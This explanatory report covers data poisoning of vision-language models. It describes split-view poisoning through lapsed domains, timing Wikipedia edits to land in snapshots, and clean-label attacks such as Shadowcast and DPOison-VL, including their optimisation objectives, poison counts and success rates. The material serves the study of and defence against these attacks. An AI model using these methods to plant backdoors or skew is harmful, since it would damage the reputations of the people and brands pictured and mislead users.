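# Bias and Reputational Harm from Poisoned Training Data in Image-Understanding AI

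## What poisoning, skew and reputational harm mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes a picture, usually with a question, and responds in text, or that matches pictures to text. People use VLMs to describe photographs to blind users, moderate uploads, read charts and search image collections. Companies and laboratories train them on enormous numbers of pictures with words attached, most of them supplied by strangers. This makes the models vulnerable to data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. A poisoned model might describe one group of people as criminals more readily than another, or name a make of car that isn't in the picture. A skew is a systematic difference, not justified by the pictures, in how a model describes different groups or brands. Reputational harm is the loss of standing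 or trust that may follow for the people or brand described, or for whoever makes or runs the system.

### From picture to answer

A VLM might be given a photograph of a woman in a white coat at a desk, with an open laptop in front of her, and asked "What is this person's job?" Modern VLMs process the photograph and question with three parts, as Vo (2026) explains in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*. A vision encoder turns the picture into features, which are lists of numbers. A connector translates the features into a form that a language model accepts. The language model, the same kind of program that runs a text chatbot, then produces the answer.

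The arithmetic is short, and *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) sets it out. The encoder E cuts the picture x into small square patches and produces one list of numbers for each; a picture 336 pixels on a side, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, yields 576 lists. The connector P converts each list separately into the number format that the language model uses for words. The language model f then receives the converted patches, followed by the question q, as though the patches were words too:

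answer = f([P(E(x)) ; q])

The model writes its answer one word at a time, and the probability of each word depends on the image patches, the question and the words already written.

That formula does not separate what came from the picture from what the language model learned earlier from text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* therefore runs each test twice, once with the picture and once without it ("blind"), and attributes only the difference to the picture. This distinction matters for skew. If the model answers "nurse" for the woman in the white coat, the encoder may have given her features close to those of nurses, or the language model may link women in white coats with nursing whatever the picture shows.

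A VLM's output takes one of three forms, and each can be skewed. A description is free text, such as "A nurse fills in forms at her desk." A decision is a label or a yes or no: "Is this person a doctor?" "No." A ranking is an ordered list of pictures for a search phrase. Many ranking systems place pictures and phrases in one shared space of numbers and sort the pictures by how close they lie to the phrase, without a language model writing anything. A skewed ranking is harder to dispute than a skewed description because it contains no false sentence that somebody can read. If a female doctor's photograph appears on the ninth page of results for "doctor", she is unlikely ever to find out.

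### Two training stages, both fed by strangers

The first stage is contrastive pretraining. The builders show the model pictures with captions from the web, and training makes the features of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. OpenAI's CLIP, the 2021 model whose approach later models followed, learned from 400 million such pairs. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), OpenAI kept only pairs whose text contained an entry from a list of common words and names, and it never released the set. The open collection LAION-5B has 5.85 billion pairs. Its captions are largely alt-text, the short description that a website's author attaches to an image, so anyone with a website can write one. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a set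 of 100 billion pairs from the web. The builders of that set removed harmful images and personal information but applied no quality filter to the full set.

LAION-5B's makers ran every image-caption pair through CLIP and dropped those with low similarity. This filter catches captions that don't fit their images, but not captions that fit well and were written to influence a model.

Instruction tuning comes later and uses far less data. It trains the model to behave like an assistant, using pictures with questions and example answers. In the widely copied recipe that *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) follows, the builders first train only the connector, on 558,000 image-text pairs, and then the connector and language model together, on 665,000 instruction examples. They usually leave the vision encoder frozen, so poisoned examples at this stage affect the connector or the language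 model. Poisoned web pairs instead affect the encoder, which other builders may then reuse in their own systems. Vo judges that in many deployed models, instruction tuning shapes the user's experience as much as the architecture or the pretraining data does.

Small, curated datasets can still contain data from many outside sources. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) assembled *FineVision*, a set of 24 million instruction examples, from more than 200 public datasets collected from dataset hubs, shared cloud drives, code repositories and project websites. They removed broken files and unsafe content, and reviewers audited random samples. Such audits are good at finding faults that run through a whole dataset but much worse at finding a handful of planted examples. Suppose 100 of 665,000 examples are poisoned. The poison rate, meaning the share of training examples that are poisoned, is 0.015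 percent, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 random examples has about a 14 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. Among CLIP's 400 million pairs, the same 100 would make up 0.000025 percent.

Some developers then train the model on people's judgments of which answers are better. *DPOison-VL* (2026) treats this preference data as another route for poisoning and focuses on attacks that alter only the images, leaving the preference labels unchanged.

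The largest commercial models draw on similar sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure for the European Union, reports more than a billion images. It lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets from the Hugging Face hub, the company's own web crawler, private third-party datasets, and synthetic data from other AI models. OpenAI reports the same size range for GPT-6 Astra's image data. Outsiders cannot trace much of this data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review of these disclosures by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

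### What counts as poisoning

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. This implies two conditions, that someone changed the data and that they did so to change the model. Five other problems can produce the same bad answer without meeting both conditions.

Bias from unrepresentative data is unintentional, but that doesn't lessen the harm to the people misrepresented. Web collections contain fewer pictures of some groups, languages and places than of others, and Vo traces uneven performance and systematic errors to those gaps. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* likewise links bias to training data. A lopsided set of genuine photographs with true captions is poisoning if someone assembled it to steer a model and ordinary bias if it accumulated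 without that intent, even though the two sets could be identical. A 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq argues that the distinction still matters because the investigation, legal analysis and repair all differ. Hallucination, in which a model confidently reports things that are not there, also needs no attacker, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) class it as mainly a reliability problem in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*.

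An attacker can also make an already trained model give a wrong answer by changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. The attack doesn't change the model, so users with unaltered pictures still get the normal answer. Poisoning puts the fault in the model itself, so it can affect people who use the model in the ordinary way.

Hidden instructions exploit a model's tendency to follow commands. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes commands that attackers hide in an image or sound file and that the model follows as if the user had typed them. NIST uses the term indirect prompt injection when the command is in outside material that the system fetches, such as a web page. For example, a shop could hide the words "recommend this product" on its page. Removing that page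 ends the effect, whereas deleting a poisoned web page after training does not change the trained model.

Tampering with the model file is hard to distinguish from data poisoning by looking at outputs. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, left the training data unchanged and added a small piece of dormant logic to the model's definition. In one scenario, a question containing the word "car" would push the model towards naming BMW regardless of the make in the photograph. In another, the change shifted the mix of men and women in image-search results. Searching the training data would not reveal the cause, which is in the file that the operator downloaded. NIST classifies this kind of attack as model poisoning.

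### Clean labels, backdoors and triggers

In the crudest form of poisoning, a photograph of a cheeseburger has the caption "a fresh green salad", and anyone who looks at it can see the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, a reviewer sees a picture that appears to match its text. For example, an attacker might take a photograph of a salad with the caption "a healthy salad" and alter its pixels, too slightly for the eye to notice, so that the encoder gives it features close to those of a cheeseburger. The model then learns to connect cheeseburgers with health. The attack *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) works this way.

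In older work on image classifiers, "clean-label", as NIST uses the term, means that the attacker cannot choose the labels. With a VLM, the attacker often writes the caption as well, and "clean" means only that the caption matches the picture. Both uses describe how the planted data looks and leave open the attacker's aim, which might be to make the model worse at everything, to change its answers about a few chosen subjects, or to plant a backdoor. The second and third aims matter most for skew.

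A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. For example, a model might describe shop fronts accurately unless there is a small yellow sticker in the window, in which case it reports that the shop looks dirty. Ordinary tests contain no yellow stickers, so they don't reveal the backdoor.

According to NIST's glossary, a trigger must be rare in normal use, or people will notice the odd behaviour. That holds for an attacker who wants to activate the behaviour personally. Someone who wants to damage or promote a brand needs many ordinary users to encounter the behaviour. A common trigger word such as "car" makes that possible, and so does poisoning with no trigger, but both give people more chances to notice.

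### Who loses standing

The most obvious victims are the people in the pictures, who may never have used the system. If a photo service describes a teacher as a prisoner, her pupils' parents may read the description before she does. Skew can harm a group even when no single description is scandalous, because the system repeatedly describes people in that group in slightly worse terms.

A poisoned model can harm a brand by disparaging its products, attaching its name to another company's faulty products, or leaving it out of answers and rankings where it belongs. Favorable treatment can also be harmful. Customers who notice that an assistant keeps recommending one make of car may suspect the manufacturer of paying for it, even if the manufacturer had no part in it.

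The third party is whoever made the system or runs it, and these are often different organisations. As the Mondaq commentary points out, a business can inherit poisoned behaviour through somebody else's model, a public dataset or an outside labelling firm. Customers see only the name on the app, so the business may have to explain an insult whose origin it cannot trace. Early news coverage will be much the same whether an attacker or ordinary bias caused it.

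### Two rates

Researchers who test an attack usually report its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Suppose an attacker wants a model to label cars of every other make as brand A. If the poisoned model does this for 150 of 200 photographs of other makes, the attack success rate is 75 percent. That rate is hard to interpret without the same measurement on an unpoisoned model. If an unpoisoned model already mislabels 6 of the 200 as brand A, or 3 percent, the attack accounts for 72 of the 75 points.

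The success rate also depends on what testers count as success. Briglia and colleagues made their tampered models refuse harmless questions and reported success rates from 98.7 to 100 percent, counting an answer as a refusal if it contained one of a list of set phrases. Checking whether an answer names a brand is nearly as easy. Judging whether it describes a group less respectfully is much harder, and two teams could score the same answers differently.

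The false negative rate is the share of true cases that a model misses, and it suits measuring skew in a model's decisions. Suppose a model must mark every doctor in a library of 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show male doctors and 100 show female doctors. If it misses 8 of the men and 30 of the women, its false negative rate is 8 percent for men and 30 percent for women, and the gap of 22 percentage points is a measure of the skew. A model that marked everybody as a doctor would have a false negative rate of zero, so testers also need to count the wrong marks. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a model that made only these 38 mistakes would still be 99.6 percent accurate.

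## How manipulated pictures and captions enter training data

The simplest way to poison a training set is to publish a captioned picture and hope that a crawler collects it. The attacker cannot know whether a builder will use the pair, and *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker in this position. Other methods remove much of this uncertainty by exploiting a builder's reliance on other people's pictures, schedules or labels.

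### Links whose pictures can change

The largest public image-text datasets are tables in which each row holds a picture's web address and a caption. Their builders leave out the pictures because storing billions of them costs too much and distributing them raises copyright and privacy problems. CommonPool, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion pairs, takes this form. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone who wants to train on it must run a program to download their own copies of the pictures from the listed addresses. By then, Hugging Face, which hosts the table, had counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its smaller subsets, including half a million in October 2024.

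The curator may have filtered the pictures carefully on the day of collection, but a later user gets whatever each image address serves on the day of download. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack on this gap split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different things at the same address. The easiest method uses a lapsed domain name. If a website's owner stops paying for the name, somebody else can register it and serve new pictures from the old addresses. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the dataset, but can look for addresses whose captions already contain a useful word.

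Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets released between 2010 and 2022. Expired domains had hosted 0.29 percent of the pictures in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, and 6.48 percent of those in PubFig, a much older set of celebrity faces. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could already have taken over 0.1 percent of it, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links and some domains had expired in that time.

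The researchers registered six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, returning an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, such as domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. By comparing how the pictures looked, they found one such domain in Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of about 3 million picture-caption pairs, and it was serving advertisements. They found no malicious case among the LAION-400M domains they sampled. The search covered these two datasets and ended in 2022.

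### A thousand borrowed captions

An attacker can mislead a model by replacing pictures, without writing any captions. Carlini and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP-type model on LAION-400M after swapping pictures in their own local copy. They chose ten object names, such as "apple", and for each name found 1,000 image links on purchasable domains with captions containing that name. They replaced all 1,000 pictures with copies of a single unrelated picture, so the model was trained on that picture paired with 1,000 captions about apples, for example. After training, the model classified six of the ten substituted pictures as the object named in their captions.

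In the same training run, the researchers paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions marked as unsafe in LAION's records. The safety filter supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion compares a picture's features with those of a list of sexual or otherwise unsuitable concepts. When the filter used the poisoned model's features, it wrongly flagged nine of the ten pictures.

The poison rate for each target was 1,000 in 400 million, or 0.00025 percent, as the paper's main text states. The appendix gives 0.000025 percent, which is ten times too low. The researchers planted all 20 sets at once to save money, so the training data held about 20,000 altered pictures in total, or 0.005 percent. Ten pictures per goal is a small sample, and six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

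A false "unsafe" flag can be worse for a picture's owner than a wrong label. If the filter flagged a swimming teacher's publicity photograph, a website that relied on it might refuse the upload or hide it from search, and she might learn only that the picture had broken a rule on sexual content. The flag would also give a false impression of her to any client or employer who saw it.

Dataset builders use the same kind of score to decide which pictures future models learn from. The non-profit LAION (2024) removed about 176 million entries, 3 percent of the original, to make the stricter version of its revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, using an "unsafe" score of 0.45 as the cutoff. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) excluded pictures that scored above 0.5 on a LAION classifier that used CLIP features. If somebody had poisoned the encoder that supplied those features, the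 teacher's photograph could be left out of later datasets without anyone telling her.

### Content hashes

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from every byte of a file. Changing a single byte produces a different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly make another file that matches an existing one. The curator publishes a hash beside each picture's web address. The user's download program recomputes the hash and discards any picture that doesn't match, including one served by an attacker who has taken over the address.

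After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, maintainers published hashes for six of the ten datasets: CC3M, the larger Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Checking pictures against these hashes also rejects harmless changes, because websites resize pictures, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions, all of which alters the bytes. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their 2018 hashes. A strict check would have discarded about 62 percent of the pictures still online.

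A perceptual hash tolerates small changes better, because pictures that look alike get similar fingerprints. It would keep most of the re-encoded pictures, but it would also let through poison designed to match, because it ignores the slight pixel changes used in clean-label poisoning.

CommonPool's makers built in a check from the start. The table described in *DataComp* (2023) has a column of SHA-256 hashes, a widely used type, which its makers label a safeguard against data poisoning. Other datasets vary:

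| Dataset | What users download | Protection against a swapped picture |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool (2023) | Pictures from links across the web | SHA-256 hash |
| Re-LAION-5B (2024) | Pictures from links across the web | MD5 hash, an older type |
| COYO-700M (2022) | Pictures from links across the web | Perceptual hash only |
| MMC4 and OBELISC (2023) | Pictures and text from links across the web | No content hash when Carlini and colleagues checked |
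| Public Domain 12M (2024) | Pictures from the maintainers' own archive | Maintainers control the copies |

Hashes offer protection only when downloaders check them. Img2dataset, the program behind 77 percent of the download traffic Carlini and colleagues recorded, can do this, but its PyPI page still listed verification as off by default in October 2026. The page recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some rejected pictures are good ones that websites have slightly changed. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's makers kept hashes optional for a similar reason: many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. AI companies disclose so little about their data that outsiders can seldom tell whether a particular model's builders ran the check.

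A matching hash also proves only that a picture has not changed since it was hashed. LAION computed its hashes in early 2023, the year after it released LAION-5B. If an attacker had swapped a picture before then, the replacement would now pass the check. So would a picture that had already been manipulated when the curator first collected it.

### Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit

Wikipedia bars crawlers from its live site but publishes a complete copy of the English edition twice a month, and many language datasets draw on those copies. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next copy. But the copying program works through the articles in a regular order, and someone who estimates when it will reach an article can edit just beforehand. Volunteers then correct the live page, but the false version remains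 in the copy. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

To estimate how often it would work, they averaged the following product over all articles:

(1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0) × (1 − the chance that someone undoes it before the copy)

A false edit is most likely to end up in the copy if it is made just before the page is copied, because editors then have little time to undo it. With the best timing and cautious assumptions, about 6.5 percent of false edits to English Wikipedia would have survived. Across the other languages the researchers examined, the median was 8.2 percent and the highest 25.3 percent, partly because smaller editions have more predictable copying times. The researchers based these estimates on 18 months of edit records and made no edits themselves. They expect that editing limits and bans would stop anyone from rewriting 6.5 percent of the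 encyclopedia, so the figure is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit survives into the copy.

Waiting before collecting data weakens the attack because reviewers have more time to catch bad edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share caught from 50 to 90 percent. Meyer and colleagues applied the idea to pictures by waiting two weeks between listing files from Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's picture library, and downloading them, so that the site's volunteers could review new uploads. A delay helps only when reviewers can see the fault, so a clean-label picture could still pass unnoticed. It would also do little for Common Crawl, which has no moderators to correct its pages.

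### Shared datasets and other people's labels

Builders often make new datasets from parts of old ones. LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en, so a swapped picture can reach people who never used the original dataset. Recalling such data is difficult. When LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child abuse images, it could only urge people who held copies or derived datasets to delete or clean them.

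Hubs offer a check on the files they host. In jwkirchenbauer's Hugging Face discussion *File checksums*, a user asked how to verify a large download, and a staff member replied that the hub's file names could serve as SHA-256 hashes. Comparing hashes confirms that the download matches the upload, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest uploader or changes to pictures that the file only links to.

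Attackers could also poison training data through the people who label it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that builders often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning web data.

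Software increasingly writes the captions. Meyer and colleagues had an AI model caption Public Domain 12M, partly to keep personal information in the original text out of the dataset. This prevents a website's author from planting a false caption directly, but an attacker can target the captioning model instead. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that captioning models misdescribed them. A builder who collected those pictures would then generate the false captions using their own software. The attack succeeded more than 73 percent of the time against commercial services from Google and Microsoft, whose inner workings the researchers could not see. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) changed 7 of a picture's 577 patches and made captioning models produce chosen captions, including offensive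 ones, in 94 to 96 percent of attempts.

These altered pictures are adversarial examples when someone shows them to a finished model, and they become poison when the resulting captions enter a training set. Wu and colleagues studied models that generate pictures. VLM builders who train on machine-written captions face the same risk, although the effect on their models may differ.

### How few examples are enough

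Early experiments needed very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP-type models on CC3M after adding a few copies of one picture, each with a false caption. With three such pairs among 3 million, the model gave that picture the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40 percent of the time. With 15 pairs in a different dataset of 15 million, the rate was 20 percent. Planting a backdoor needed more poisoned pictures. About 300 among 3 million, or 0.01 percent, made the model misclassify pictures bearing a small trigger patch about half the time. A backdoor plausibly needs more because it has to change the model's answer for any picture with the patch, rather than for one known picture.

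Yao and colleagues made the attack succeed more often by choosing the false captions more carefully. They trained on 1 million image-caption pairs and gave each of 24 target pictures 35 false captions. The attack succeeded on 23 of the 24 targets (95.83 percent), compared with 62.5 percent for an earlier method.

In tests on text models, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that larger training sets did not dilute the effect of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), giving larger models proportionately more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The 250 documents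 made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models, although they see more clean text, also learn from fewer examples.

Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and the test used a text model rather than a VLM. The same researchers got similar results for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The evidence for image-text training is thinner. Yao and colleagues found that success rose with the poison rate and levelled off at 35 false captions per picture, but they used training sets of 1 million pairs, 1/400 the size of CLIP's. The older results are hard to compare because 3 poisoned pairs in 3 million and 1,000 in 400 million are similar rates (0.0001 and 0.00025 percent) but very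 different counts. The LAION test tried only one number of poisoned pairs, and its attacker could not write the captions, so it did not establish the minimum needed.

The amount of poison needed also depends on the attacker's aim. Planting one behaviour may take a roughly fixed number of examples, but making the whole model worse requires competing with all the clean data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) therefore treats overall quality as a function of the poison rate. Skewing a model against a whole group without a trigger would mean changing its answers to many different pictures, so the figure of 250 is a poor guide to how much poison that would take.

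Two tests on VLMs cover fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller. In *Phantasia* (2026), a backdoor planted with 1,000 poisoned samples succeeded 73.07 percent of the time on a question-answering task, and one planted with 3,000 succeeded 73.27 percent of the time. On a captioning task, both amounts gave about 20 percent. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that picture triggers that worked poorly on the open model LLaVA-1.5 at a poison rate of 1 percent all worked reliably at about 5 percent. In an instruction set of 665,000 examples, 5 percent is about 33,000, which would be hard for one dishonest contributor to hide, but in a company's own set of 10,000 it is only 500.

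## How poisoned examples change a model's description of a picture

Shadowcast is the clean-label attack in which an altered photograph of a salad teaches a model to call cheeseburgers healthy. It works at the instruction-tuning stage and changes how a VLM describes unaltered pictures in answer to ordinary questions. Xu and colleagues define the attack by two concepts. The original concept is the subject the attacker wants the model to misdescribe, such as Donald Trump, and the destination concept is what the attacker wants the model to write instead, such as "Joe Biden". The attacker can add picture-text pairs to the training set but cannot control the training or the finished model.

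### Building one poisoned pair

The attacker starts with a real photograph of the destination concept, here Joe Biden, and a text that must fit the photograph, or a reviewer would notice, and state the concept plainly. Automatic captions often leave the concept out. A caption for a nutritious meal may list the food without mentioning health, and a model trained on it would learn little about health. Xu and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each caption to emphasise the concept.

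The attacker then alters the photograph's pixels slightly, so that people still see Biden while the vision encoder produces features close to those of a photograph of Trump. In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the altered picture x_p that solves this problem:

minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖_∞ ≤ ε

Here x_d is the genuine photograph of Biden, x_o is a photograph of Trump, and x_p is the altered copy of x_d that will go into the training set. F is the vision encoder, and F(x_p) and F(x_o) are the features it produces for x_p and x_o. The double bars with the subscript 2 denote the straight-line distance between those features. The double bars with the subscript ∞ denote the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε (epsilon) is the cap on that change. Minimising the distance brings the features of x_p close to those of the Trump photograph, while the cap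 keeps x_p looking like Biden.

Real features contain many thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the encoder gives the Biden photograph the features (2, 9) and the Trump photograph the features (8, 1), which are 10 apart. If the altered Biden photograph has the features (7.4, 1.8), it is only 1 away from the Trump photograph. The language model receives the features and never the pixels, so its input is nearly the same as it would be for the Trump photograph.

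During tuning, the model receives features close to (8, 1) along with a text about Joe Biden, and training makes the words "Joe Biden" more probable after such features. When somebody later uploads an ordinary photograph of Trump, its features fall in the same region and the model answers "Joe Biden". Xu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, as builders usually do at this stage. Freezing helps the attacker because the similarity in features arranged beforehand still holds during training. The fault is therefore in the parts that training changes, mainly the language model, and a builder who inspected the encoder would find it unchanged.

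To make the pictures, the attacker needs a copy of the encoder but not the whole model. Many builders reuse public encoders, so a copy is often easy to get.

### Wrong names and slanted descriptions

Xu and colleagues distinguish two uses of the method. In a Label Attack, the destination concept is a name or category. Besides the Trump-to-Biden task, they made a model misidentify a car's check-engine light as its low-fuel light, which could lead a driver to refuel when the engine is failing. In a Persuasion Attack, the destination concept is a claim or a point of view. For example, the model describes junk food as healthy and nutritious, or playing video games as good for children's physical health.

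Users will find the Persuasion Attack much harder to notice than a misidentified image. Anyone who knows the two politicians can see that the name is wrong, and a driver can look up the warning light in the manual, but a photograph of a burger doesn't show its nutrients. The model may describe the bun, cheese and lettuce correctly and then praise their protein and vitamins, and some of that praise is true, since lettuce does contain vitamins. The slant becomes visible only when someone compares the model's answers about many burgers with those of an unpoisoned model.

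Persuasion attacks are also harder to test for, because a simple word search can miss them. For the label tasks, Xu and colleagues counted a success when the answer mentioned Joe Biden and didn't mention Donald Trump, which a program can check by searching for the names. But an answer such as "The food is good for health" expresses the attacker's claim without using the phrase "healthy food". For the persuasion tasks, the researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judge whether each answer agreed with the destination concept. Human raters reviewed 270 answers for each task and agreed with its judgments 99 percent of the time.

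The two kinds of error also damage reputations differently. When a model misnames a politician, people can easily share a screenshot of the mistake, and the operator can apologise and fix it, whereas a favourable description of junk food may draw no complaints even after thousands of people have seen it.

### What the original tests found

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 pictures with detailed descriptions, to which they added 5 to 200 poisoned pairs. They then tested the model on 200 photographs of each original concept that they had not used to make the poison.

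With 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1 percent of the set, the attack succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on the label tasks. With more than 50, it succeeded over 95 percent of the time on the politicians and over 80 percent on the warning lights. It also worked when the researchers reworded their questions. The model's scores barely changed on two standard benchmarks, one of which, VizWiz, consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. A builder who ran only those benchmarks would have seen no sign of a problem.

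In the video game task, LLaVA-1.5 tuned only on clean data already described the games as good for physical health on about half of the test pictures, so the attack's success rate on this task means little until the tester subtracts that baseline. Xu and colleagues took the result as evidence that the attack works even on subjects where the model starts out neutral. The task may also have been easier, because the model already gave the target description about half the time.

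The researchers tested only four tasks, and the tuning set was small. A general set of 3,500 pictures probably contains few photographs of either politician, so there were few correct examples to counter the poisoned pairs. The same 50 pairs might have failed in a larger set with hundreds of correctly captioned photographs of Trump. The researchers also used only one set size, so the results don't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the data.

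The attack weakened when the attacker had to guess which model the victim would use. Xu and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 on poisoned pictures made with two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. The attack's success rate was generally lower than when they made the pictures with LLaVA's own encoder, but it still rose as they added more poison, except when they used MiniGPT-v2 to make the junk food pictures.

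Human raters also scored the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance to the picture. The poisoned models' answers stayed coherent and mostly relevant, with a small drop in relevance for junk food. The raters did not report whether the answers had changed their own view of the food, so the effect on readers is unmeasured, and "persuasion" refers only to the attacker's aim and the style of the text.

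### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and follow-up work on newer models is limited. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which only 11 concerned attacks on training. Three later projects tested Shadowcast or its central technique as a baseline for other attacks, and their results range from total failure to moderate success.

*BackdoorVLM* (November 2025), a benchmark for planted behaviours, tested Shadowcast on LLaVA-1.5 and on Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model, and recorded no successes on either. According to the paper, Shadowcast suits swaps between similar things, such as one politician for another, but the test required a swap between very different categories.

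Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, had much more success with another swap between seemingly distant concepts, making models describe people as dogs. The Shadowcast attack did this 56 to 66 percent of the time across four models, including Qwen2.5-VL. Their poison rate was 5 percent, about five times that of *BackdoorVLM*, which may explain part of the difference in success.

*DPOison-VL* (October 2026) comes closest to the original experiment because it reuses the Trump-to-Biden pictures. It tests them on Qwen3-VL, a newer model family, and at a different stage, preference training, where each example contains a picture, a question, a better answer and a worse one. A poisoned example shows an altered photograph of Biden and correctly marks "Joe Biden" as the better answer and "Donald Trump" as the worse. When the researchers altered the pictures by matching features, as in Shadowcast,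 the model identified only 12.5 percent of Trump photographs as Biden.

| Test | Model | What the attack had to achieve | Poison rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Name Trump as Biden, through instruction tuning | Above 1.4% | Over 95% |
| *BackdoorVLM* | LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Swap a concept for one from a distant category | About 1% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Four models, including Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Describe people as dogs | 5% | 56–66% |
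| *DPOison-VL* | Qwen3-VL 2B | Name Trump as Biden, through preference training | 2% | 12.5% |

The *DPOison-VL* test changed both the model and the training stage, so either could account for its low figure. None of the three projects repeated the original instruction-tuning experiment on a 2026 model, so their results don't show whether newer models are less vulnerable to the attack.

The attack that *DPOison-VL* proposes in place of feature matching did much better. Its designers start from a margin, a number that is positive when the model favours the right answer about photographs of Trump and negative when it favours "Joe Biden". They then estimate how one step of training changes the margin:

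margin after ≈ margin before − η × g_t · (g_c + g_p)

In this formula η (eta) is the size of the training step, g_t is the direction of parameter change that raises the margin fastest, and the dot measures how closely two directions agree. The terms g_c and g_p are the directions that raise the training error on the clean and the poisoned examples, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. The attacker can influence only g_p, and so alters the pixels until g_p agrees with g_t as closely as possible. Each step that reduces the error on the correctly labelled Biden pictures then also lowers the margin on pictures of Trump.

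This attack poisoned 2 percent of about 12,000 preference pairs and made the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL identify Trump as Biden 79.8 percent of the time. The rate was zero in the comparison run without altered pictures. The poisoned model still identified Biden correctly in 86 percent of his photographs, against 88.5 percent in the comparison run.

The attack also worked on the junk food task. At a 2 percent poison rate, it succeeded 97 percent of the time on the 2-billion-parameter model and 87 percent on the 8-billion-parameter one. On InternVL3.5, another recent model, it succeeded 48.5 percent of the time, rising to 73.5 percent at a 5 percent poison rate. The researchers don't give the rate for an unpoisoned model on this task, so some of these answers might have occurred without poisoning.

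This attacker has a full copy of the model before preference training, which Shadowcast does not require. Pictures made for one model again worked less well on another. Poison prepared with the small Qwen3-VL caused the politician error only 12.5 to 20.5 percent of the time on three other models, though it made those models call red traffic lights green in 41 to 59 percent of cases. Some InternVL models often refused to identify people even before the poisoning. Such refusals give the attacker fewer names to change, but they do not protect against a slanted description of someone's food or work.

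### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

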